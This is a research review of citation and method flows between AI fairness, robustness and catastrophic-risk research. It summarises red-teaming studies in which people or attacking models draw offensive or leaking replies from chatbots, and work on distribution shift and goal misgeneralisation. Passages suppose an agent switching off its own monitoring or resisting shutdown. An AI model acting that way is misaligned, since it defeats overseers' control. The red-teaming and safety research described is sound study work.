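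Toney and Probasco also listed the ten works that papers in the 18 clusters cite most. Five are about adversarial attacks, three about explaining a model's decisions, and two about federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. Each topic corresponds to a single cluster, and none of the ten is about fairness.

This may reflect the size of the clusters more than neglect of fairness. The count includes citations from a work's own cluster, so works from a large cluster can fill the list mostly through citations from within it. The top work, on explaining classifiers, had 4,364 citations and the tenth had 2,288. A fairness paper could have been essential reading in its own cluster, and familiar to many people outside it, with far fewer citations. A better measure would count only citations from other clusters.

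Toney and Probasco's chart of links between clusters comes closer to that. It leaves out citations within a cluster and draws a line when there are more than four citations in a year. However, it includes only papers with a trustworthiness keyword in the title or abstract and has no table of counts from which to calculate a ratio.

Even such a table would cover only two of the three groups. The cluster on AI risks and futures is not among the 18, and Toner and Acharya did not look for fairness clusters. Both studies also predate most research on the safety of large language models. CSET changed the clusters that Toner and Acharya had used when it redrew the map in August 2021, and it continues to add papers, so the same topics may have different boundaries now.

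### Two influential reading lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which helped set the safety agenda, cites 170 works. Six of these, or 3.5%, appear in a one-line entry on how to stop machine-learning systems from discriminating. They include a paper on hiring algorithms and *Fairness through awareness*, an early mathematical treatment of the subject. The discussion of distribution shift cites more than 60 works, many of them from statistics and econometrics.

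Six seems a reasonable number for 2016. FAccT and AIES did not exist yet, and Amodei and colleagues wrote that they supported fairness research but had chosen to write about accidents. They expected "fruitful intersection" between the two, and one of their proposed experiments involves both, though they don't present it that way. They suggest training a speech recogniser on standard recordings and testing whether it reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. A recogniser that is confidently wrong about certain accents would also be unfair to the people who have them.

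Hendrycks and colleagues had a much larger fairness literature to draw on in 2021, but of their 213 references, they cite only one for fairness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* appears in a sentence listing related areas outside their scope. Their section on adversarial robustness cites 36 works. Limiting an agenda's scope is reasonable, but a newcomer who used this one as a reading list would learn a lot about attacks on image classifiers and almost nothing about fairness.

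An automatic count that identified fairness papers by venue would go wrong on the same list. Only two of the 213 references name FAccT or AIES as the venue, and both are mainly about something else. One is a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as policy and governance work. The other is about designing AI systems that reconcile the moral views of different people. The count would also miss the only reference cited for fairness, which appeared at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference.

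Some references are mistakes. Amodei and colleagues cite three works when they introduce a statistical technique from econometrics, and one of them is a sociology chapter called *Networks and economic life*. This looks like a mix-up between two bibliography entries, but a citation database would record it as a link between AI safety and sociology.

A citation can also introduce a criticism. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original five problems with a real case each, then looks for aspects of those cases that the existing frameworks don't handle well.

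Two agendas are far too few to represent catastrophic-risk research. They also show only citations from safety to fairness. The fairness literature might cite robustness or catastrophic-risk papers at a higher or lower rate.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive study would count how often each of the three groups cites itself and the other two. It would need papers from general machine-learning conferences as well as ethics conferences, because many fairness papers appear at the general ones. It would also need preprints and forum posts, or it would miss much of the catastrophic-risk literature. Forum posts often have hyperlinks instead of reference lists, so links to papers would have to count as citations.

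Anyone measuring citations between these fields should assign papers to groups by title and abstract, without looking at the references. Otherwise, the citations being measured would help determine the groups. Papers on two subjects, such as those on fairness under distribution shift, should count half towards each group or have their own category, because putting them in only one group would hide some of the strongest connections.

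The next step is to correct for the size of each group and the year of each paper. Let $O_{ij}$ be the number of citations from group $i$ to group $j$. One suitable ratio is

$$R_{ij} = \frac{O_{ij}}{\sum_{t}\sum_{u \le t} c_i(t,u)\,s_j(u)}$$

Here $c_i(t,u)$ is the number of citations that group $i$'s papers from year $t$ make to works in the collection from year $u$, and $s_j(u)$ is group $j$'s share of the works from year $u$. The denominator is the number of citations group $j$ would receive if researchers chose works of each age without regard to subject.

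For example, suppose fairness papers from 2023 make 1,000 citations to works from 2019 and 500 to works from 2022. If robustness papers make up 40% of the 2019 works and 30% of the 2022 works, the expected number of citations to robustness papers is 400 + 150 = 550. If the actual number is 110, the ratio is 110 / 550 = 0.2.

A ratio of 0.2 between fairness and robustness might not be unusual for AI subfields. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports observed-to-expected citation ratios for five subfields between 2000 and 2024. Ratios between the subfield labelled "AI" and the others were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, but the ratio between language processing and web search research stayed above 0.5 throughout.

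However, those numbers can't be used directly as a standard. The ratio for AI papers citing other AI papers fell from 2.0 to 0.4. With the simple formula, a group's ratios must average 1 when weighted by size, so they can't all be well below 1. The published ratios must have a different baseline, perhaps one that includes works outside the five subfields. A proper comparison would apply the same formula to every pair.

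If AI papers in general have become more likely to cite work outside their own subfield, a rise in citations between fairness and robustness researchers might have nothing to do with efforts to bring those two groups together.

The comparison should include at least 20 other pairs of machine-learning specialisms of similar size and age. Ideally, the abstracts within each pair would be about as similar as those of the groups under study, since people cite work on related subjects. But two groups that don't read each other may invent different words for the same thing and so look less related than they are, so the researchers should report the results with and without matching on abstracts.

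The competing views of the divide predict different results:

| View | Fairness and robustness | Robustness and catastrophic risk | Fairness and catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, safety and ethics | Unusually low | Normal or high | Unusually low |
| One continuous field | High | High | High |
| Ordinary specialisation | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Political dispute over artificial general intelligence | Normal | No clear prediction | Unusually low |

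"Normal" here means within the range of the comparison pairs. The fairness–robustness column is especially useful for distinguishing a general split between ethics and safety from a narrower dispute about catastrophic risk.

The citation ratios in both directions matter, because fairness researchers may use robustness methods while robustness researchers ignore fairness. Anyone estimating the uncertainty should resample whole papers instead of individual citations, because otherwise one survey with 300 references could have too much influence.

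Finally, someone has to read a sample of the citations. Two people could independently sort 600 randomly chosen passages, 100 for each of the six directions between groups, into methods used, background and criticism. If most citations of catastrophic-risk papers in fairness papers are criticism, a normal ratio would not be a sign of cooperation.

A rough first version of the citation analysis would not take long. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their collection with topic labels for each paper, which should help separate robustness from catastrophic risk within the safety half. Someone would then have to extract the reference lists and match them to the papers. The result would still lack the many fairness papers from general machine-learning conferences, where contact with robustness research is most likely, so the next step should be to add those.

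## How red teaming spread between the groups

Researchers in all three groups now call some of their work red teaming, which means searching a system for failures as an adversary would. This makes red teaming a good test of whether methods spread between the groups, though they may be using the same name for different methods.

Red teaming came from computer security and reached chatbots through research on offensive language, at first under another name. Fairness research then supplied many of the harms to look for and some of the ways to test for them. But red teaming still differs from an audit, which fairness researchers often use to test a finished system.

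### From war games to offensive language

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) traces red teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religion. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer-security specialists later adopted the practice. They imagine a particular attacker and map the weak points the attacker could exploit.

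Robustness researchers already had a tradition of attacking AI systems by making small changes to the input. But on text, such attacks often produce gibberish, which reveals little about what goes wrong when a person talks to a chatbot.

At Facebook, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed more directly from security. The "build it, break it, fix it" strategy was originally a way of writing secure programs, and other language researchers had adapted part of it in 2017. Dinan and colleagues used it as follows:

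1. The researchers build a classifier that flags offensive messages, starting with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) try to break it by writing messages that they find offensive but the classifier marks as safe.
3. The researchers retrain the classifier on the messages that got through, and the crowdworkers try again.

Three rounds produced 3,000 messages, which were subtler than the offensive messages people wrote when they weren't trying to beat a classifier. At most 3% contained profanity, compared with 18% of the ordinary offensive messages, and more of them relied on negation. A classifier trained on these messages scored 67.6 out of 100 on new ones, while one trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. However, the score on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0.

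Dinan and colleagues describe their aim as robustness to human attack. Hate speech is also a fairness problem, because it targets people for the group they belong to. So a security procedure was already helping with a problem that concerns both robustness and fairness researchers.

Fairness researchers also took the "bug bounty" from security, where companies have long paid outsiders for reporting flaws. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes at DEF CON, a hacker convention, for evidence of bias in the program that cropped its users' pictures. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the contest, later helped to organise DEF CON's public red-teaming exercise in 2023.

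### One language model attacks another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the human attackers with a language model. That model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

Perez and colleagues then trained the attacking model to draw more offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but mostly by repeating one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". An attacker that succeeds more often may therefore find fewer kinds of failure.

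The classifier was trained to recognise offensive language using the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which contains conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. Dinan and Jason Weston, two of the researchers behind the Facebook study, had helped to create the dataset. The DeepMind experiment therefore depended on the earlier group's data, which is better evidence of transfer than a citation.

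Perez and colleagues also looked for privacy breaches. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the attacking model generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's replies contained a phone number. Some were the real numbers of suicide helplines, given in the wrong context.

Of Perez and colleagues' tests, the one for bias was closest to fairness research. Earlier studies usually chose the groups to compare in advance, so they could miss groups the researchers hadn't thought of. Perez and colleagues had the attacking model suggest 10,000 groups, put each group's name into the same questions, and compared how often the chatbot's replies were offensive. The chatbot was often offensive about majority groups, such as white men, and favourable about some minorities, such as Jains. Perez and colleagues suspect that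 the chatbot's written instructions caused this.

That finding is tentative because a classifier judged the replies, and Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often biased themselves. They recommend using the method only to find possible biases for people to check.

### People attack a chatbot

Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described a much larger human exercise from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers paid 324 US crowdworkers to make chatbots behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. The chatbots came in three sizes and four types, from a plain language model to one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer.

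Only the chatbots trained on human feedback became clearly harder to attack as they grew. Human attackers are useful because they can adapt their attacks. Prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made little difference against them, although it had seemed to work well in earlier tests with fixed questions.

Ganguli and colleagues let each crowdworker decide what counted as harmful. Reviewers later labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, and the most common label was "Discrimination & injustice", followed by hate speech and violence. The crowdworkers most often chose a subject that fairness researchers study, even though the company whose chatbots they attacked had a strong interest in catastrophic risk.

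However, the labels show what the attackers tried, which may differ from what is most dangerous. About 50 people carried out 80% of the attacks. Most crowdworkers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, so they had a reason to work fast, and some reused one insult template with different groups. Nobody in the dataset tried to get malicious code. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether crowdworkers could judge an answer about weapons or chemistry.

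Companies use specialists to test for the harms that most concern catastrophic-risk researchers. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, one of which tested Anthropic's Claude 2 for risks to national security. Anthropic withheld the specific findings of that exercise as too sensitive, but it published the attacks that crowdworkers wrote in another exercise, except for some that might have contained personal details. Outsiders can therefore learn far more from the crowdworkers' exercise, although both are called red teaming.

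### What the two studies cite

Perez and colleagues cite 93 works. Judging by the titles, eight (9%) are about bias between groups of people, eleven are about privacy and data leaks, and more than a dozen are about adversarial attacks. In the Anthropic paper, nine of the 61 references (15%) are about bias. By comparison, the share is 3.5% in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues has one such reference out of 213. Two papers are a very small sample, but both draw much more on fairness research than the agendas do.

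Both papers cite two studies of unfairness in text classifiers, from the ethics conference AIES, as earlier work on finding failures in language software. One of the studies is titled *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Ganguli and colleagues also based their topic labels partly on a list of harms that language models can cause. Its authors include Abeba Birhane, a critic of bias in AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later studied the divide between safety and ethics.

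The clearest borrowing from ethics research is in the Anthropic paper's appendix, which includes a "datasheet", a standard set of questions about who made a dataset, how and why. Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of catastrophic-risk research, developed the format with several colleagues.

Both reference lists contain much less catastrophic-risk research. Perez and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues in a sentence recommending broad surveys of possible harms. The closest equivalent in the Anthropic paper is a study of adversarial training for "high-stakes reliability". Ganguli and colleagues drew more on research about the work of social-media moderators, which is outside all three groups. They cite seven works on it and interviewed people from the industry about protecting the red team from distress.

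Neither list includes a work on red teaming in the armed forces or in computer security. Ganguli and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues, Dinan and colleagues and two policy papers when they describe the practice. One of the policy papers, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), had recommended both red teams and bounties for finding bias. The term "red teaming" may therefore have reached AI laboratories partly through policy work, while the procedure came through language research. Ganguli and colleagues cite the Facebook study as red teaming, although its procedure already had another name.

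Researchers also carried the method from one lab to another. Ethan Perez, who led the DeepMind study, also co-wrote the Anthropic paper. Anthropic's Societal Impacts and Alignment groups created the dataset together, so some of the contact between the fields happened inside one company.

The usual measures would miss much of this spread. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network excludes preprints, such as the Anthropic paper. Under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scoring system, that paper would probably count as "disengaged", because it uses ethics research without discussing how ethics and safety relate.

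### Back to the ethics conferences

By 2023 red teaming was part of public policy as well as research. A US executive order issued that October, since revoked, mentioned it eight times. The order's definition covered both "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and the risk of misuse, so it used one term for a fairness problem and a security problem.

Feffer and colleagues published a critical review of red teaming at AIES in 2024. Their six cases include the 2023 DEF CON exercise, where members of the public attacked several companies' models. Each participant completed one task under a time limit. According to Feffer and colleagues, time limits push people towards harms that are easy to produce, so harder ones may go untested.

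In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Examples of the findings were published in three cases, and the full cost was not given in any. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is useful but comes close to "security theater" when companies or regulators offer it as an answer to every risk.

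Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 covered only risks that people may disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only risks that people generally agree about, such as leaks of private information. They think researchers have put too much effort into outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts.

That argument has a weakness. People often disagree about whether something demeans a group, and those outside the group may be the last to notice. Disagreement may therefore be a reason to ask more people, especially those the output describes. Feffer and colleagues partly recognise this, since they ask whose values the tests reflect and say developers should involve marginalised people directly.

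### How a red team differs from an audit

Feffer and colleagues quote an older security paper which warns that red teaming "is not an audit". People who treat it as one may share less about a system's weaknesses, perhaps because they fear a bad mark. The two also differ in what they look for:

| | Red-team exercise | Algorithmic audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | People or programs playing an attacker, often chosen by the developer | Ideally, someone independent of the developer |
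| What counts as failure | Often a single harmful output | Often a pattern, such as more errors for one group |
| What evidence results | Examples of failures and the attacks that caused them | A measured rate or a judgement against a stated standard |

An auditor could test a hiring program for bias by sending it thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The auditor needs to compare how often the program rejects each group, because any single rejection may have a good reason. By contrast, a chatbot fails seriously if it gives working instructions for a biological weapon even once.

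*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) separates red teaming from traditional tests for bias, and notes that chatbots can produce biased text in response to harmless requests. A red team that only imitates malicious users could overlook discrimination that ordinary users face.

A red team's success rate can't replace an audit either. The DeepMind chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of questions from one attacker and over 40% from another. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would receive an offensive reply, because each depends on how hard the attacker was trying to get one.

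Whether an attack succeeded is also partly a matter of opinion. Ganguli and colleagues compared four people's yes-or-no judgements of whether an attack had worked and found a kappa of only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Red teaming and auditing can be combined. Perez and colleagues asked the same questions about many groups and compared the rates of offensive replies, as an audit does, but they used an attacking model to write the questions. Audits can also examine data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which is in the same repository as Anthropic's red-team attacks, and cited the red-team paper.

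Independence is a problem for both methods. Feffer and colleagues point out that a developer's own team has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may recommend delaying a model but can't enforce it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot check of ten alignment papers, three of them on red teaming or safety evaluation. None of the ten cited an outside replication, audit or red-teaming of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

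### Transfer or a shared word?

The 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed support the view that "red teaming" is a shared word for different activities. In 20 of them, people wrote the attacks and checked the answers themselves. In another 42, AI helped with this work. A further 14 used an automated search for inputs that cause failures, and 28 targeted a particular part of the system, such as its training. Chatting with a bot for half an hour takes quite different skills from tampering with training data. Feffer and colleagues found no agreed definition that covers all of these activities.

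The practice of attacking a system, collecting its failures and using them to improve it passed from secure programming to offensive-language research and then to the AI laboratories. Citations, a shared dataset and researchers who worked on several of the studies support this account. The evidence that the laboratories got the practice from robustness research is weaker. Perez et al. and Ganguli et al. both cite work on adversarial examples, but mainly to explain how their own attacks differ.

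Fairness research clearly contributed to the early studies, but it is harder to say how much of that contribution lasted as red teaming grew. Silva and Oduro counted 422 red-teaming papers among the safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, and 22% of them mention harm to people or social groups in the title or abstract. The share is 11% for safety papers in general, 46% for safety papers on auditing (though there are only 13 of these), and 78% for ethics papers.

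The 22% probably underestimates the interest in harm to people. Silva and Oduro don't count general phrases such as "harmful content", but a paper that uses one in its abstract may test for discrimination in its main text. Someone would have to read the full papers to find out whether discrimination is still a common target, as it was in the Anthropic exercise.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint red teaming as one way for safety and ethics researchers to work through their disagreements. To help with fairness, the team would need to collect enough replies about each demographic group to compare them, as well as look for single dangerous answers. It would also need to test ordinary requests, since much discrimination happens when nobody is attacking the system.

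## How work on distribution shift spread between the groups

Researchers in all three groups study distribution shift, which is much the same mathematical problem in each group but goes by different names. A model is trained on one set of data and used on another, and it does worst on cases that were rare or missing in training. Fairness and robustness researchers have exchanged methods for handling this problem since at least 2018, and their papers cite each other. Catastrophic-risk researchers study a closely related failure in AI agents, but the paper that first demonstrated it builds on different earlier work.

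### Average loss and worst-group loss

Developers usually train a model to make its average *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, as small as possible. Suppose that the data fall into groups. Group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the data, and $R_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in that group for a model with settings $\theta$. Ordinary training then looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_g \alpha_g R_g(\theta)$$

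*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, looks for the model with the smallest loss in its worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

In this invented example, with error rates as the loss, the two rules pick different models:

| | Group 1 (90% of the data) | Group 2 (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 40% |
| Model B | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 15% |

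Model A has the lower average loss, and Model B has the lower worst-group loss. Choosing B doubles the error rate for nine people in ten, and we can't use the formula to decide whether helping the tenth justifies this. Group size affects only the average. If the smaller group made up more than a sixth of the data, Model B would have the lower average loss too.

The groups can be almost anything. A fairness researcher might use demographic groups, and a robustness researcher might use hospitals with different scanners. For a catastrophic-risk researcher, the smaller group might be the rare occasions when an AI agent could switch off its own monitoring. If one occasion in a million offers that chance, an agent that always takes it raises its average error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points.

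Group DRO also protects against changes in the mix of groups. Model A's overall error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, depending on the mix of users, while Model B's stays between 10% and 15%. The overall loss is highest when all the data come from the worst group, so minimising the worst group's loss also minimises the loss under the worst possible mix. A rule for treating minorities fairly therefore also protects against distribution shift, provided that the new data come from groups that were in the training data.

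### From fairness to robustness

Researchers at Stanford University took this idea from one field to the other in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which began with a fairness problem. If a speech recogniser serves some accents badly, people with those accents will stop using it. They then supply less training data, so the next version may serve them even worse.

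Minimising the worst group's loss would help, but an online service often doesn't know which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore tried to protect every possible group above a chosen size. Their procedure ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for the rest, so that the largest losses dominate training. They proved that a quantity calculated this way is at least as large as the loss of any such group, so reducing it limits how badly any of those groups can do. Protecting smaller groups requires more pessimistic assumptions.

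The first simulation started with two groups of equal size. Each round, 1,000 new users joined each group, and users left in proportion to the errors they experienced. Ordinary training worked about equally well for both groups at first, but small random differences grew, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared. With the new method, the smaller group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

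They also tested an autocomplete program on 1,000 online workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets, either in African-American English or in what the researchers call Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers assigned the dialects, which the workers didn't necessarily speak. The researchers only simulated the longer-term effects on user numbers.

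Hashimoto and colleagues justify their aim with the political philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the most for the worst-off group. They say their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the worst-off group it protects may not have suffered discrimination.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned to groups that the developer knows in advance. In one of their tests, Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with water behind 95% of the waterbirds and land behind 95% of the landbirds, so a model can do well by relying on the background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

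At first, group DRO helped little or not at all on two of the three tests. A large neural network can memorise its training data, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so the average and the worst group both look perfect. Sagawa and colleagues dealt with this by limiting how closely the network could fit the training data or by stopping training early. In their final comparison, group DRO gave up a few points of average accuracy and gained much more in the worst group:

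| Task | Average: ordinary training | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary training | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

A simpler method, showing the model equal numbers of examples from each group, did nearly as well on the pictures. It raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on hair colour, in each case more than 85% of the improvement from the more complex method. On the sentences, it slightly lowered worst-group accuracy.

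The transfer from fairness to robustness is easy to document here because Sagawa and colleagues cite the 2018 paper, and Hashimoto and Percy Liang worked on both papers. Judging by the titles, nine of the 64 references (14%) concern differences in treatment or performance between groups of people. One is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of face-analysis programs. Neither paper cites work on catastrophic risk, although the 2018 paper cites a speech-recognition study by Dario Amodei, who also led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In a network that classified authors instead of papers, that citation would count as a link between fairness and catastrophic-risk research.

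The groups are also linked through funding. Both papers acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the work on catastrophic risk. Its money helped develop a fairness method, whether or not catastrophic-risk researchers cited it.

Two fairness papers from 2020, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* and *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, also cite the 2018 paper. But worst-group methods draw on other earlier work too. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) cites work on game theory and a 1991 paper about sharing capacity fairly in data networks. Two fields that use the same formula may have got it from a common source, so citations and shared authors are better evidence that ideas passed between them than the formula is.

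### Finding the groups automatically

Group DRO needs somebody to label the groups. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, found a way to avoid much of that work, and say that fairness methods for unknown groups inspired it. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model, which may learn a shortcut such as judging a bird by its background.
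2. Sort the training examples into two groups so that the relation between the model's output and the right answer differs as much as possible. On Waterbirds, most of the birds on unusual backgrounds end up together.
3. Train a new model to do well in both groups, for example with group DRO.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true labels. Another test used census records that the researchers altered so that race and sex helped predict income in training but led to wrong predictions later. Ordinary training scored 31.1%, a fairness method from 2020 scored 61.3%, and the new method scored 78.8%.

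The method depends on the first model taking the wrong shortcut. When Creager and colleagues changed a digit-recognition task so that an ordinary model learned the digits' shapes instead of their colours, the ordinary model did well and the new method failed. The method also does not completely remove the need for group labels, because the researchers still used worst-group accuracy to choose the training settings in a test with online comments.

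Creager and colleagues also matched methods from the two fields. Some of the pairs are:

| Aim | Method for distribution shift | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The same average loss in every group | Risk extrapolation (REx) | Conditional-value-at-risk (CVaR) fairness |
| The smallest worst-case loss when the groups are unknown | Distributionally robust optimisation | Fairness without demographics |
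| Outputs that mean the same thing in every group | Invariant risk minimisation | Group sufficiency |
| Similar predictions for cases with the same true answer | Conditional adversarial learning | Equalised odds |

In the third pair, group sufficiency could apply to a program that predicts who will repay a loan. Among people with a score of 70%, the same share must repay in every demographic group. Invariant risk minimisation sets an equivalent requirement for a medical model across hospitals. The same mathematics can apply directly to both, although the reasons for wanting the result are different.

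*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) presented this work to readers interested in ethics. It adds that the right objective in fairness depends on one's view of the world and on the situation, which the table can hide. A hospital that wants a model to work elsewhere mostly cares about accuracy, but two people who both want a fair lending program may disagree about which row of the table to use.

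In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) proposed a single method for fairness and for generalising to new settings, with mathematical guarantees for both. They tested it on synthetic data and handwritten digits, which is a reasonable check of the theory but is little evidence of how the method would treat people.

Much of this exchange took place at general machine-learning conferences. Hashimoto and colleagues and Creager and colleagues published their papers at ICML, and Sagawa and colleagues published theirs at ICLR. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left these conferences out of their ethics collection, so the lack of bridging papers on robustness in their study doesn't rule out such exchanges.

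### Where worst-group training helps

Several of the same Stanford researchers then helped to build *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for testing such methods on more realistic data. It contains ten datasets, including wildlife camera photographs, satellite images, computer code and tissue slides from five hospitals. *WILDS* distinguishes two kinds of shift. In *subpopulation shift*, the test groups all appear in training but in different proportions. In *domain generalisation*, the test data come from groups absent from training, such as patients at a new hospital.

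Ordinary models did markedly worse after the shift on all ten datasets, but group DRO beat ordinary training on only one, in which models classify online comments as toxic or not. The groups in that dataset are comments that mention particular identities, such as Black or Christian. An ordinary model was right 92.2% of the time overall but only 56.0% of the time in its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

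On the hospital slides, ordinary training scored 93.2% at familiar hospitals and 70.3% at a new one. Group DRO scored 68.4% there, but the results varied too much between runs for that difference to be meaningful. We would expect this from the mathematics. Minimising the largest loss among known hospitals protects against a different mix of those hospitals, but a new hospital may have problems that none of them had.

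The comments dataset was also the only one with a pure subpopulation shift. So the method worked best on the problem closest to its origins in fairness, where the disadvantaged group was a small part of the training data.

Koh and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the satellite-image model differed between world regions only when they tested it on images from after the training period. An auditor who checked the model before release, using recent data from the training period, could have found no regional unfairness even though the model would be less accurate for some regions a few years later.

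Koh and colleagues also tried to include a policing dataset from New York's "stop-and-frisk" programme. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Models performed very differently across racial groups, but training a model only on the groups with the worst results, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, did not help. Those groups were already most of the data, making up more than 90% of the stops.

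Koh and colleagues suspect that the data were noisier for those groups, possibly because of biased policing. Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were a fifth as likely to have one as white people stopped for the same reason. They left the dataset out because distribution shift did not explain the disparities, and they oppose both the policy and any machine-learning version of it. Giving a group's data more weight, as worst-group training can, does not repair data that an unjust practice has distorted.

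### Goal misgeneralisation

The failures discussed so far have been wrong predictions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that take actions to earn a reward. In an unfamiliar setting, such an agent may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

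Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

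"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal its developers meant. The researchers expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it matches the intended one in training and is easier to learn. Under their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little of the intended reward, but its behaviour is better explained as pursuing some reward than as acting without a goal.

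CoinRun closely resembles Waterbirds. Running right corresponds to the background, and the coin to the bird. In both, the model learns something that works in training but fails when two things that occurred together in training no longer do. Langosco and colleagues note that their problem can resemble cases in which a classifier relies on unreliable features.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

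Two per cent is surprisingly small, given that having about 5% of birds on the "wrong" background was not enough for ordinary training on Waterbirds. This may be because a game can generate many new levels, while a network can easily memorise 56 pictures.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports another solution, in which an agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the new levels without reward information. This test is easier than the original, in which the agent never saw the new kind of level before the test.

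Langosco and colleagues worry more about a competent agent with the wrong goal than an incompetent one, because an incompetent agent causes accidents while a competent one can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. An advanced system might also stop people from shutting it down. In support, they cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and other work on catastrophic risk, including the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe the same kind of failure under robustness. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to book flights by credit card but chooses the wrong destination.

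Langosco and colleagues also mention robustness research when they introduce their problem, but not fairness research or worst-group optimisation. They cite neither of these in their argument, their definition, or their coin, maze and treasure-chest experiments.

The researchers are more closely connected than those citations suggest. David Krueger, who co-wrote the CoinRun study, had earlier led *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). Creager and colleagues pair REx with a fairness method in their table, and Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen worked on both their paper and the REx paper. The REx paper also cites research on training models under fairness constraints.

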